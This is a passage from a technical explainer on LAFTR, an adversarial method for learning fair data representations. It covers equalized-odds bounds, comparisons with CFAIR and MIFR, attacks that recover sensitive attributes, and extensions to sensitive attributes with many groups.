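For Y = 0 this is the gap in false positive rates. For Y = 1 it is the gap in approval rates, which equals the gap in false negative rates. The two parts add up to ΔEO(g), and the best adversary h* scores at least as high, so

$$L_{Adv}^{EO}(h^*) \geq \Delta EO(g) \quad \text{for every } g$$

Madras and colleagues write out the case in which group 0 has both the higher false positive rate and the higher false negative rate. Their adversary copies the classifier for one label and inverts it for the other:

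$$h(z,y) = \begin{cases} g(z) & \text{if } y=1 \\ 1-g(z) & \text{if } y=0 \end{cases}$$

This adversary predicts group 0 whenever the classifier makes a mistake. For example, a second lender might wrongly approve 50% of the men who would default and 20% of the women, and wrongly refuse 30% of the men who would repay and 10% of the women. Its ΔEO is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. An adversary that predicts "man" for every mistake identifies 50% of men and 80% of women among those who would default, which contributes 0.30. Among those who would repay, it identifies 30% of men and 90% of women, which contributes 0.20.

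The last step of the published proof has a misprint. It gives the term for group 0 with Y = 1 as the average of h, but the term should be the average of 1 − h, as in the definition of the score at the start of the proof.

The best adversary's score equals the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z among people with Y = 0, plus the same distance among people with Y = 1. If both distances are zero, every classifier built on Z satisfies equalized odds.

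When the distances are not zero, this bound can be looser than the one for demographic parity, because the adversary sees each person's label and a vendor does not. Suppose Z has two digits. Among people who would default, the first digit records sex and the second is a coin flip. Among people who would repay, the first is a coin flip and the second records sex. The adversary uses the label to choose the right digit, so it scores 2. Without the label, no rule based on the two digits gives a ΔEO above 1. The bound is never more than twice the largest ΔEO a vendor could achieve, since a vendor can always exploit whichever label has the larger distance.

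The guarantee also covers only the label used in training, unlike the bound for demographic parity, which does not depend on a label and so holds whatever the vendor predicts. The digit that records who would repay satisfies equalized odds exactly for repayment. But if a vendor used the same digit to predict something unrelated to repayment or sex, such as left-handedness, 80% of men and 50% of women would get a positive prediction at each value of the new label, for a ΔEO of 0.60. Madras and colleagues trained their health encoder with one label, an index of a patient's risk of death, and then measured ΔEO on ten other medical labels, so the theorem does not cover those tests.

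### What goes wrong without the label

An adversary that receives only Z can miss severe violations of equalized odds, because the gaps at the two labels can cancel. Suppose Z is a single digit, and these shares of people have a 1:

| | Men (S = 0) | Women (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Would default (Y = 0) | 80% | 20% |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 20% | 80% |

A vendor who approves everyone with a 1 has a gap of 0.60 at each label, so ΔEO is 1.20. Now let an adversary without the label output a when Z is 1 and b when Z is 0. At each label, its score is its average output for women minus its average output for men:

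$$Y=1:\quad (0.8a + 0.2b) - (0.2a + 0.8b) = 0.6(a-b)$$

$$Y=0:\quad (0.2a + 0.8b) - (0.8a + 0.2b) = -0.6(a-b)$$

The sum is zero for any a and b, so training would not change this representation, however strong the adversary. An adversary that also receives the label can output Z for people who would repay and 1 − Z for people who would default, which scores 1.20.

Without the label, the adversary in effect tests for demographic parity in an adjusted population where half of each group would repay. In that population, half of the men and half of the women have a 1, so the example passes.

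The example's numbers are extreme, but the pattern is common. The gaps have opposite signs whenever a classifier is less accurate for one group at both labels, as with the second lender. An adversary that saw this lender's decisions but not the labels could score at most 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, although ΔEO is 0.50. The first lender approves men more often at both labels, so its gaps don't cancel, and an adversary without the labels could score the full 0.40.

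The label is easy to overlook in Madras and colleagues' paper because the loss formula shows Z as the adversary's only input, and the label is mentioned as an input in a footnote. Xu and colleagues leave out the label when they restate the loss for equalized odds, writing the adversary as h(Z), and they carry the same omission into LAFTR-CF, their extension of LAFTR to other conditioning variables. Adversaries that receive a prediction instead of a representation also need the label for equalized odds. Holistic AI's *Adversarial Debiasing*, the documentation for a software tool with such an adversary, specifies the prediction alone for demographic parity and the prediction plus the true label for equalized odds.

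Adding the label as an input is not enough if the adversary is too simple. In the example, it has to predict "woman" when Z and Y are equal and "man" when they differ. This is the "exclusive or" problem, and no linear model can represent the rule. A linear adversary can at best use Z to predict gender for one label but not the other, which gives a score of 0.60. LAFTR's adversary has a hidden layer, so it can represent the rule, though it still has to learn it.

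### A separate adversary for each label

Zhao and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their method, CFAIR, by training two adversaries, one on people with Y = 0 and the other on people with Y = 1. Neither needs the label as an input, because it is the same for everyone that adversary sees. In the notation used here, the objective is

$$\min_{f,g}\ \max_{h_0,h_1}\quad BER\big(g(Z), Y\big) - \lambda\Big(BER^{0}\big(h_0(Z), S\big) + BER^{1}\big(h_1(Z), S\big)\Big)$$

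BER is the balanced error rate, which Zhao and colleagues define as the false positive rate plus the false negative rate (many other authors take the average). Each superscript is the label of the people over whom that adversary's rate is computed. For adversaries that output only 0 or 1, the sum of the two rates in the large parentheses equals the sum of the four cell averages in LAFTR's loss. The best pair of adversaries in CFAIR therefore measures the same thing as LAFTR's best single adversary with the label.

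The methods differ more in training. Zhao and colleagues replace the balanced error rate with cross-entropy, weighted so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The adversaries still benefit from averaging within cells, but they learn faster from confident mistakes than they would with absolute error.

CFAIR also trains the classifier that predicts Y with the balanced error rate, where LAFTR uses an ordinary loss, to make the two groups' overall error rates similar as well. Suppose the lender's classifier satisfies equalized odds, with a false positive rate p and a false negative rate q in both groups. Its overall error rate is 0.2p + 0.8q for men and 0.5p + 0.5q for women, a difference of 0.3 × |p − q|. Zhao and colleagues prove the general version, in which the difference between the groups' true outcome rates replaces 0.3. Since |p − q| is at most p + q, reducing p + q also limits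 the difference in error rates.

They also prove that under exact equalized odds, ΔDP cannot exceed the difference in true outcome rates. In the lender's case, the approval rates differ by 0.3 × |1 − p − q|, which is at most 0.30. So an owner who chooses equalized odds departs only so far from demographic parity, provided the groups' representations match within each label.

Zhao and colleagues also tested CFAIR-EO, which has CFAIR's two adversaries but an ordinary classifier loss, to isolate the effect of the adversaries. On Adult it reduced the equalized odds gap more than LAFTR did, and they credit both the second adversary and the switch to cross-entropy. Both changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. They say only that LAFTR has one adversary, not whether that adversary received the label. If it didn't, cancellation might also explain part of the difference.

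Using a separate adversary for each label is practical with two labels. But conditioning on a variable with more values requires more adversaries, which is why Xu and colleagues reject CFAIR for conditional fairness.

### Four definitions of ΔEO

Madras and colleagues' sum and Xu and colleagues' weighted average are not the only ways to combine the two gaps into ΔEO. Zhao and colleagues take the larger gap. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, a method that builds on LAFTR, use half the sum. The first imaginary lender, whose gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, gets four different values:

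| Definition | Calculation | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | 0.30 + 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | larger of 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.30 |
| An and colleagues | ½ × (0.30 + 0.10) | 0.20 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.10 | 0.17 |

The sum is at least as large as each of the other three, so the best LAFTR adversary's score is an upper bound on all of them. Madras and colleagues' figure is twice An and colleagues' figure, but no fixed factor converts Xu and colleagues' figure into either.

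The definitions can even rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders. On Adult, about 75% of people are low earners and 25% are high earners. Suppose one classifier has a gap of 0.02 among low earners and 0.12 among high earners, and another has gaps of 0.08 and 0.02. The second is fairer by Madras and colleagues' definition (0.10 against 0.14), but the first is fairer by Xu and colleagues' definition (0.045 against 0.065).

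## How well LAFTR's fairness holds up in tests

Madras and colleagues tested LAFTR on two datasets, each with two groups. On the Adult census data, they checked whether each adversary loss does best on the criterion it was designed for. On the Heritage Health data, they checked whether classifiers built on a frozen encoder stay fair when they predict medical conditions not used to train the encoder. Other researchers have since attacked LAFTR's representations with stronger adversaries and retrained LAFTR to compare it with newer methods.

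### Matching the loss to the criterion

Madras and colleagues tested LAFTR on the Adult data, which hold more than 40,000 records from 1994, with income above $50,000 as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained encoders with the losses for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, varied the adversary's weight γ, and plotted the classifiers' accuracy against ΔDP, ΔEO and ΔEOpp. When a gap was small, the loss designed for that gap tended to give the highest accuracy. A data owner who wants equalized odds therefore has some reason to use the equalized odds loss rather than rely on the demographic parity loss to shrink every gap.

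At larger gaps the ranking was uneven, which the paper attributes to the instability of adversarial training. Some of that instability isn't visible in the curves, because each curve includes only the results that no other result beats on both accuracy and fairness, which leaves out settings that failed. Each point is a median over seven classifiers trained on the same encoder, which reduces the effect of chance in training the classifier but not in training the encoder against its adversary.

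### Transfer to new predictions

Madras and colleagues trained the encoder with the equalized odds loss on the Heritage Health data, which cover more than 60,000 patients. The label was whether a patient's Charlson Index, which estimates the risk of death over the next several years, was above zero, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient was over 70. They then used the frozen encoder for ten new tasks, each of which was to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim that year for one group of conditions. These were the ten most common of 46 groups, and the share of patients who had filed a claim ranged from 9% to 60% across them.

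They compared LAFTR with four other models. One predicted each condition directly from the original data. The other three were also encoders trained on the Charlson Index: one with no fairness term, one with a fairness penalty on its predictions, and one with an adversary that received only the prediction and the label. The table gives ΔEO for five of the tasks, under the dataset's own codes, and the mean over all ten:

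| Task | Original data | LAFTR | No fairness term | Fairness penalty | Output-only adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUMENT | 0.419 | 0.199 | 0.419 | 0.332 | 0.450 |
| METAB3 | 0.510 | 0.439 | 0.579 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
| RESPR4 | 0.181 | 0.051 | 0.160 | 0.223 | 0.091 |
| SKNAUT | 0.324 | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.315 |
| TRAUMA | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.261 | 0.158 | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.249 |

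LAFTR was the fairest model on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three, it trailed the fairest model by 0.003, 0.030 and 0.032. Madras and colleagues describe its loss of accuracy as only marginally worse than the other models'.

The size of the improvement is less clear. The paper's text says that LAFTR reduced ΔEO by about 20% on average, relative to predicting from the original data. But the ten rows of its table give an average reduction of about 41%, and the paper does not explain the difference. By the same calculation, the other three encoders reduced ΔEO by only 6% to 7%, so LAFTR did much better on either figure.

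The equalized odds theorem does not cover new labels, so the improvement is only an experimental result. It was also far from complete, since LAFTR's false positive and false negative gaps on METAB3 still added up to 0.439.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, repeated the transfer test on five of the same conditions. They aimed for demographic parity and trained the encoder without any label. The classifier was a support vector machine, a different kind of model from the networks used in LAFTR's training. These are averages over five runs:

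| Task | ΔDP, no fairness | ΔDP, LAFTR | Accuracy, no fairness | Accuracy, LAFTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 0.110 | 0.103 | 66.5% | 64.2% |
| METAB3 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 66.9% | 66.2% |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.062 | 0.047 | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| NEUMENT | 0.302 | 0.170 | 75.9% | 73.0% |
| RESPR4 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 73.0% | 72.7% |

LAFTR reduced the gap on all five tasks, by 19% on average, but only barely on METAB3. Kim and colleagues' own method, which replaces the adversary network with a single sigmoid unit, reduced the gap by 46% on average at about the same accuracy.

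LAFTR did much better on two other datasets in the same study. On ACSIncome, a newer counterpart of Adult, it reduced ΔDP from 0.135 to 0.027, while accuracy fell from 71.6% to 69.4%. On a set of Wikipedia comments rated for toxicity, ΔDP fell from 0.042 to 0.021 and accuracy from 80.2% to 79.0%. So LAFTR usually makes ordinary classifiers fairer, but the reduction in ΔDP ranged from 2% to 80% in this study.

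### What a fresh network can recover

All these results concern vendors who are indifferent to fairness. To simulate a vendor who wants to discriminate, Madras and colleagues trained a new network to predict the patients' age group from each frozen health representation. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time.

| Representation | Accuracy of the fresh network |
|---|---|
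| No fairness term | 78.7% |
| Fairness penalty | 78.4% |
| Output-only adversary | 78.7% |
| LAFTR | 76.1% |

LAFTR's encoder removed a little over half of the fresh network's advantage over chance in predicting age group, and the other two fairness methods removed almost none. The network still did better than chance on LAFTR's representations, so the groups' representations were not identical.

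These accuracies are a poor measure of how different the representations were because the larger group dominates them, which is the same objection Madras and colleagues raise to cross-entropy. With 74% of patients in the larger group, a network could reach 76.1% accuracy by identifying all of that group and 8% of the smaller one, for a group-normalized score of 0.08. It could also reach 76.1% by identifying all of the smaller group and 68% of the larger one, for a score of 0.68. The total variation distance between the two age groups was therefore at least 0.08, and a vendor could have produced a ΔDP at least that large, but the accuracy sets no useful upper limit.

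This leakage also does not prove that the encoder failed at equalized odds, which allows Z to reveal whatever the label reveals about S. In Balunović and colleagues' version of the health data, which sets the age cutoff at 60, 79% of one age group and 48% of the other had the positive label. Someone who knew only the label could guess the age group correctly 69% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing the larger group. A proper test of equalized odds would give the fresh network each patient's label and score its guesses separately for each label.

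Madras and colleagues also measured the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the groups' averages over a family of smooth functions of Z. It was 0.000027 for LAFTR and 0.011 for the encoder with no fairness term. One version of the output-only adversary scored 0.000034, nearly as low as LAFTR. But the fresh network predicted age group from that version's representation as well as from that of the encoder with no fairness term. A tiny discrepancy is therefore poor evidence that a representation hides S.

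### Stronger attackers

The guarantee depends on the best possible adversary, but LAFTR's adversary on Adult had only eight hidden units. To test how much that matters, Balunović and colleagues trained LAFTR-DP on Adult with γ = 2, then trained new networks to predict sex from the frozen representation. A network the same size as the original adversary had a balanced accuracy of 72.05%, and a larger one, with three layers of 200 units, reached 84.58%.

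On the group-normalized score, the small network scored 0.44 and the large one 0.69. A vendor could approve everyone the large network labels a man, which would produce a ΔDP of 0.69. An owner who tested the representation only with the small network would therefore have underestimated the possible harm by at least 0.25. This does not contradict the theorem, because the small network was far from the best adversary.

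The result is weaker evidence against LAFTR than it looks, because γ = 2 may have been too low in this setup. LAFTR predicted income with 86.09% accuracy, while an ordinary network trained on the original data in the same study reached 85.0%. The encoder had apparently given up no accuracy for fairness, and even an attacker of the original size could predict sex fairly well. A higher γ might have hidden sex better. The comparison still shows that an owner can't judge a representation by testing it against an adversary of the size used in training.

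A starker example is MaxEnt-ARL, another adversarial method in the same comparison, which trains the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible. Attackers from the training family had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, no better than guessing, so the representation would have passed the owner's own test. But after a simple preprocessing step, an attacker reached 85.18%.

Balunović and colleagues proposed normalizing flows as a remedy. With these invertible networks, one can calculate how likely each representation is in each group, and so what the best adversary would do. On Adult, they calculated that no adversary could exceed 61.12% accuracy, and the one they trained reached 59.56%. Accuracy in predicting income was 84.43%, about 1.7 percentage points below LAFTR's. The limit holds only for their estimate of the original data's distribution, so it too could fail if that estimate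 were poor.

These attacks date from 2021, but *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) still cites the tendency of learned representations to fail against more powerful classifiers. Even a simple classifier may be enough. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) uses adversarial training, though not LAFTR itself. Its adversary's predictions became steadily less correlated with the hidden attributes during training, yet a logistic regression fitted afterward still recovered a considerable amount of information about them. The logistic regression had the advantage of being fitted to a representation that was no longer changing.

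Non-adversarial methods also leak the sensitive attribute. *FairSplit* (2026) divides a representation into a "fair" part and a "sensitive" part and gives the classifier only the fair one. A logistic regression predicted the sensitive attribute less accurately from the fair part than from the whole representation, but a network with two hidden layers of 256 units recovered it in every setting tested. On the Adult dataset, such networks predicted the attribute almost equally well for all the methods compared, with results differing by at most 2.1 percentage points.

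### Unstable training

The guarantee can fail if the adversary is weak. It can also fail because two training runs can produce very different encoders, as in Balunović and colleagues' artificial example.

Kim and colleagues found similar behavior on Adult. They trained LAFTR with two optimizers, each at two learning rates. With Adam, which Madras and colleagues had used, the trade-off between accuracy and ΔDP changed considerably between the two learning rates. They also plotted every result over a range of fairness weights, not just the best ones. Many of LAFTR's results were bad, whereas those of their own method changed smoothly as the weight increased. They suggest that a simpler adversary is less likely to leave training stuck at a poor solution.

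For an owner, this means that raising γ does not reliably increase fairness. The owner has to train several encoders and test each one, preferably against attackers stronger than the original adversary. Every comparison that uses LAFTR as the baseline is also harder to interpret, because a poor result may come from a poorly chosen learning rate. Researchers, including Kim and colleagues, have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's.

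### LAFTR as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

LAFTR is still a common baseline. *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (2025) trains it on three datasets (Adult, Dutch and Crime) with five random splits of each, and Luo and colleagues include it among six baselines. But papers now use the name for several different procedures. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) uses a version for equalized odds called LAFTR-EO-CE, which replaces the absolute error with cross-entropy and the small encoder with a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. The study chose the adversary's weight by searching within the training data for Adult and three other datasets, but used one fixed weight for the CelebA face images.

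Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, compared LAFTR with their own non-adversarial method, DAP. DAP rewards a classifier for being accurate and for being equally accurate in every group. They used Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, with race reduced to African American or not. The COMPAS label is whether a defendant reoffended within two years. To test each representation, they trained one random forest to predict the label from it and another to predict the sensitive attribute.

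DAP had the lowest ΔEO and ΔDP on both datasets. LAFTR was not even second on either measure:

| Dataset | Second-lowest ΔEO | Second-lowest ΔDP |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Edwards and Storkey's method | Edwards and Storkey's method |
| COMPAS | CFAIR | Edwards and Storkey's method |

Sahyouni and colleagues show LAFTR's results only as curves, without exact numbers. The ranking is still informative, because Edwards and Storkey's adversary uses cross-entropy, which Madras and colleagues had found to give a worse trade-off than the group-normalized loss on Adult when unfairness was low. That advantage evidently does not hold in every setup. One possible reason is training time, since Sahyouni and colleagues report training for 20 passes through the data, compared with Madras and colleagues' 1,000. If LAFTR also got only 20 passes, its adversary, which learns slowly from confident mistakes, may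 have been far from fully trained.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for LAFTR. The data describe law school applicants, 93% of them white. The models predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median, using only their admission test score and undergraduate grades. Coston trained an ordinary logistic regression and two LAFTR models, one with an adversary for race (white or nonwhite) and one with an adversary for gender. Both LAFTR models used the demographic parity loss, with an adversary weight of 1, a reconstruction weight of 0.1 and 150 passes through the data. The representation had 32 numbers and the adversary had 64 hidden units, both larger than in the original Adult experiment.

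Coston then measured how well each model's predictions ranked people on several outcomes, including ones it was not supposed to predict. The table gives the probability that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Outcome | Logistic regression | LAFTR, race adversary | LAFTR, gender adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades above median | 0.626 | 0.596 | 0.625 |
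| Cumulative grades | 0.655 | 0.624 | 0.656 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.763 | 0.646 | 0.763 |
| Race | 0.895 | 0.638 | 0.893 |
| Gender | 0.502 | 0.491 | 0.496 |

Although the logistic regression was trained to predict grades, its predictions distinguished people by race far better than by grades. LAFTR's race adversary removed most of this racial information, lowering the score for race from 0.895 to 0.638. Predictions of grades became slightly worse, and predictions of bar exam results worsened more.

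One can translate these figures into ΔDP. If a model ranks people by race with probability A, there must be some cutoff at which the shares of white and nonwhite applicants above it differ by at least

$$1 - \sqrt{2(1-A)}$$

This is 0.54 for the logistic regression and 0.15 for LAFTR. A school that used LAFTR and admitted everyone above that cutoff would still have a ΔDP of at least 0.15. These figures describe only the predictions of LAFTR's own classifier, and an attacker with access to all 32 numbers in the representation might recover more.

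Coston also reports that LAFTR with the race adversary fails a formal test of whether a model predicts its intended outcomes better than it predicts race. The test recalibrates the model's scores separately for each outcome, then ranks the outcomes for each person by the size of the prediction error.

This failure is weak evidence against LAFTR, because a model whose scores contained no information about race would fail too. If a model gave every applicant the same score, after recalibration it would predict a 93% chance of being white for everyone. Its cross-entropy would be 0.07 for each white applicant, compared with about 0.69 for an outcome that half of all people have, such as above-median grades. Race would look easy to predict only because nearly everyone in the data is white. Similarly, in Coston's own results, the logistic regression also failed the test for high family income,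 which 8% of applicants had, although its probability of correctly ranking two people by income was only 0.54.

The model with the gender adversary passed the test for gender, but so did the logistic regression, whose predictions already had almost no relation to gender. The gender-adversary model's figure for race was 0.893, almost the same as without an adversary. LAFTR's encoder learns to hide only the attribute that its adversary is trained to predict, so an owner who wants to protect both race and gender has to include both in S.

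## Sensitive attributes with more than two values

Madras and colleagues write the adversary's error for one person as |h(Z) − S|, which works when S is 0 or 1. Using this formula with more groups would require numbering them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and treating those numbers as quantities. Mistaking group 0 for group 2 would then count as twice the error of mistaking it for group 1, even for ethnic groups, which have no natural order.

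This can hide severe unfairness. Suppose there are three groups, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and Z is a single digit that is 1 for everyone in group 1 and 0 for everyone else. A vendor could use Z to approve all of group 1 and nobody else. An adversary that ignores Z does best by always predicting 1, and its average errors in the three groups add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. An adversary that uses Z can predict 1 whenever Z is 1, but it has to make the same prediction for groups 0 and 2, so its average errors in those two groups add up to at least 2. Z gives the adversary no advantage, so training would leave the encoder unchanged. If the group that Z identifies had been numbered 0, the adversary could have used Z to halve its total error, and training would have begun to hide the group.

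Luo and colleagues point out that covariance has the same problem, because it also treats group codes as numbers. LAFTR's decoder also receives S as a single number, but that is easy to fix. In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) give their decoder one digit per group, with a 1 for the person's group and a 0 for every other.

### Three replacements for the adversary

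A K-way classifier is a single network that outputs a probability for each of the K groups. Alternatively, a data owner could train a separate adversary for each pair of groups, or one for each group that distinguishes it from all the others.

| Adversary | Networks for K groups | K = 5 | K = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-way classifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One per pair of groups | K(K − 1)/2 | 10 | 153 |
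| One per group, against the rest | K | 5 | 18 |

Madras and colleagues' guarantee survives with a K-way classifier, though in a looser form. The derivation below extends their proof and is not a result from their paper. Write P_k for probabilities within group k, and let the adversary's score be the sum of its accuracies in the K groups, minus 1:

$$L_{Adv}^{K}(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k(h=k) - 1$$

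An adversary that always predicts the same group scores 0, and one that is always right scores K − 1. With two groups, the score equals the original LAFTR-DP score.

With more than two groups, Luo and colleagues define ΔDP as the largest difference in approval rates between any two of them. Take any classifier g, and let i be the group it approves most often and j the group it approves least often. An adversary can predict i for everyone g approves and j for everyone g refuses. It is wrong about all the other groups, and its score is

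$$P_i(g=1) + P_j(g=0) - 1 = P_i(g=1) - P_j(g=1) = \Delta DP(g)$$

The best adversary h* scores at least as high, so its score is still an upper bound on ΔDP for every classifier that a vendor could build on Z.

The largest ΔDP that any vendor can produce is D, the largest total variation distance between any two groups. With two groups, the best score equals D. With more, it can be higher. The best adversary predicts the group in which a given z is most likely. Let E_k be the set of representations for which it predicts group k. These sets cover every representation exactly once, so the probabilities P₁(E_k) add up to 1, and one can put them in place of the 1 in the score:

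$$L_{Adv}^{K}(h^*) = \sum_{k=2}^{K}\big(P_k(E_k) - P_1(E_k)\big) \leq (K-1)\,D$$

The sum has K − 1 terms, and each term is at most the distance between group k and group 1. The best score therefore lies between D and (K − 1)D.

The adversary's score can reach the upper end of this range. Suppose there are five groups and Z takes five values. Each group gets its own value with probability 0.24 and each of the other four with probability 0.19. The best adversary correctly identifies 24% of each group, so it scores 5 × 0.24 − 1 = 0.20. But any two groups' distributions differ by only 0.05, so no vendor can produce a gap larger than that, and the guarantee of 0.20 is four times larger than it needs to be.

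A score of 0.20 could also come from four identical groups and a fifth at a distance of 0.20 from them. In that case, the guarantee is exact. Training would penalize both representations equally, although a vendor could do four times as much harm with this one as with the other.

Pairwise adversaries remove the ambiguity. The best score for each pair is the distance between those two groups, so the largest score is exactly D. Adding up the scores would reintroduce the looseness, since the ten pairs in the first example would total 0.50. The drawback is the number of networks, each of which must stay close to its optimum as the encoder changes.

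Comparing each group with the rest errs in the opposite direction, because it can understate the largest gap between two groups. Suppose there are five groups of equal size and Z is either 0 or 1. Z is 1 for 60% of people in one group, 40% in another and 50% in each of the other three. A vendor can produce a gap of 0.20 between the 60% and 40% groups. But the 60% group differs from the average of the rest, 47.5%, by only 0.125, and no other group differs from the rest by more. An owner who took 0.125 as the limit would underestimate the gap a vendor can produce.

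The owner can correct for this. If π_i and π_j are the groups' shares of the population, and T_i and T_j are their best scores against the rest, then

$$TV(P_i, P_j) \leq (1-\pi_i)\,T_i + (1-\pi_j)\,T_j$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.20, which equals the true gap. D is always less than twice the largest score.

For equalized odds, the owner would compute any of these scores separately for each label and add the results. This gives 2K cells, and a conditioning variable with many values would produce many more.

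### Whether LAFTR can handle many groups

Published opinions conflict on how well adversarial methods handle sensitive attributes with many values. In *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019) split the Heritage Health patients into 18 groups, using nine age values and two genders. They state that LAFTR cannot be applied to these data because it relies on a statistical distance between two groups. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that one strength of adversaries is that they extend easily to many categories, whereas the usual non-adversarial penalties compare only two groups at a time.

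Song and colleagues are right that LAFTR's published loss does not handle attributes with more than two values, but the loss is the only obstacle. Their own method, MIFR, also trains an adversary to predict S from Z, using a K-way classifier scored by the log of the probability it gives to a person's true group. This worked with 18 groups. Nothing in LAFTR's encoder, classifier or alternating training would prevent it from using the same kind of adversary and loss.

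MIFR is designed to keep as much information about X in Z as possible while limiting the mutual information between Z and S. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is 0 when they are independent. A variant, L-MIFR, adjusts the weights on its fairness terms during training until the limits hold, so the owner does not have to tune them by hand.

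Song and colleagues compared L-MIFR with LAFTR on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute:

| Method | ΔDP | ΔEO | ΔEOpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-MIFR | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.026 |
| LAFTR, demographic parity loss | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
| LAFTR, equalized odds loss | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| LAFTR, equal opportunity loss | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

The LAFTR encoder trained for each measure did best on it. L-MIFR came second on every measure with a single representation, so an owner who does not know which criterion will matter might prefer it. However, L-MIFR's downstream classifier was a logistic regression, while LAFTR's was a network with a hidden layer. The comparison also involves only two groups, so it does not show how either method would perform with 18.

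For the 18 groups, Song and colleagues report mutual information instead of ΔDP, which they regard as undefined for more than two groups. With the limit on their adversary's estimate set to 0.30, the mutual information was 0.17 when the adversary took one training step per encoder step, and 0.28 when it took ten.

These values guarantee almost nothing about ΔDP. Luo and colleagues quote a bound for K groups, which Gupta and colleagues had derived:

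$$I(Z;S) \geq f(\alpha\,\Delta DP), \qquad f(V) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}V^2 \text{ for small } V$$

Here I(Z;S) is the mutual information and α is the smallest group's share of the population. With 18 groups, α is at most 1/18, so even the worst possible ΔDP, 1, guarantees only that the mutual information is at least about 0.0015. A measured value of 0.17 therefore does not rule out any gap, however large. The K-way score is more useful here because its looseness depends on the number of groups, not on the size of the smallest one.

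Kehrenberg and colleagues tested their own adversarial method, which is not LAFTR, on hair color (three values) and combinations of age and gender (four) in photographs of celebrities, and on ink color (ten) in images of handwritten digits. The version of their method most like LAFTR removed almost all the ink color information when every color had a single shade, but it did worse as the shades within each color varied more. The decoder received only the name of the color, so the encoder had to keep the exact shade in Z for accurate reconstruction. Age bands and ethnic labels could cause the same problem, because they leave out differences within each group that may still reveal who belongs to it.

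They also warn that an encoder may learn to evade its current adversary instead of removing the information, and that the two can keep cycling however large the adversary is. To counter this, they trained against several adversaries at once, five for the digits and ten for the photographs. After each pass through the data, they restarted each adversary from scratch with a probability of 20% in the digit experiment and 33% in the photograph experiment. A K-way adversary is easy to define, but it has the same training problems as the two-group version.

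### Small groups

Attributes with many values usually include some rare values, and the K-way adversaries of Song and colleagues and Kehrenberg and colleagues use cross-entropy, which gives rare groups little weight. *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of adversary for face photographs when only a few, 5% in the main experiments, are labelled with the sensitive attribute. It tests the method mainly on attributes with two values and also extends it to attributes with more.

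Qi and colleagues prove that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the best encoder gives every group the same distribution of Z. The proof also shows how heavily training penalizes an encoder that has not got that far. Apart from a constant, the encoder's penalty against the best adversary is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,KL(P_k \,\|\, P)$$

where π_k is group k's share of the population, P is the distribution of Z over everyone, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A group's share multiplies its term in the sum.

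The Income data that Luo and colleagues used, from the 2018 census survey of California, show how much this can matter. The sensitive attribute is marital status. In the data, 52% of people are married, 35% never married, 9% are divorced, 2% are widowed and 2% are separated. If Z identifies every widowed person and reveals nothing else about marital status, the penalty is about 0.10. If Z instead identifies every married person, the penalty is 0.69. The group-normalized K-way score is 1 in both cases, and so is the ΔDP that a vendor could produce.

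Small batches are a bigger problem for within-group averaging here than they were for the high-earning women in Adult. Nearly half of all batches of 64 would lack widowed people, separated people, or both. A data owner could use larger batches or draw equal numbers from each group.

### FRG and its test on held-out people

Luo and colleagues trained LAFTR on the Income data as a baseline for FRG, their procedure for testing a finished encoder on reserved data. The owner chooses a limit ε on ΔDP and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. FRG reserves a tenth of its training data for the test and uses the rest in two stages.

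Candidate selection trains an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct X while keeping an upper confidence limit on ΔDP below ε. A temporary adversary, trained for one to ten steps per encoder update, estimates ΔDP. Because the estimate repeatedly reuses the same people, it tends to be too low, so FRG inflates the confidence interval by a factor that the owner sets. Under strict limits, the results are sensitive to this factor. On Adult, with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, no encoder passed the final test when the factor was 1.5 or less. With a factor of 2, every encoder passed, but a classifier trained on Z ranked a random high earner above a random low earner only 59% of the time. With a factor of 2.25, that fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

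In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed while a separate adversary learns to predict S from Z. For two groups, Luo and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta DP = \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}, S)|}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

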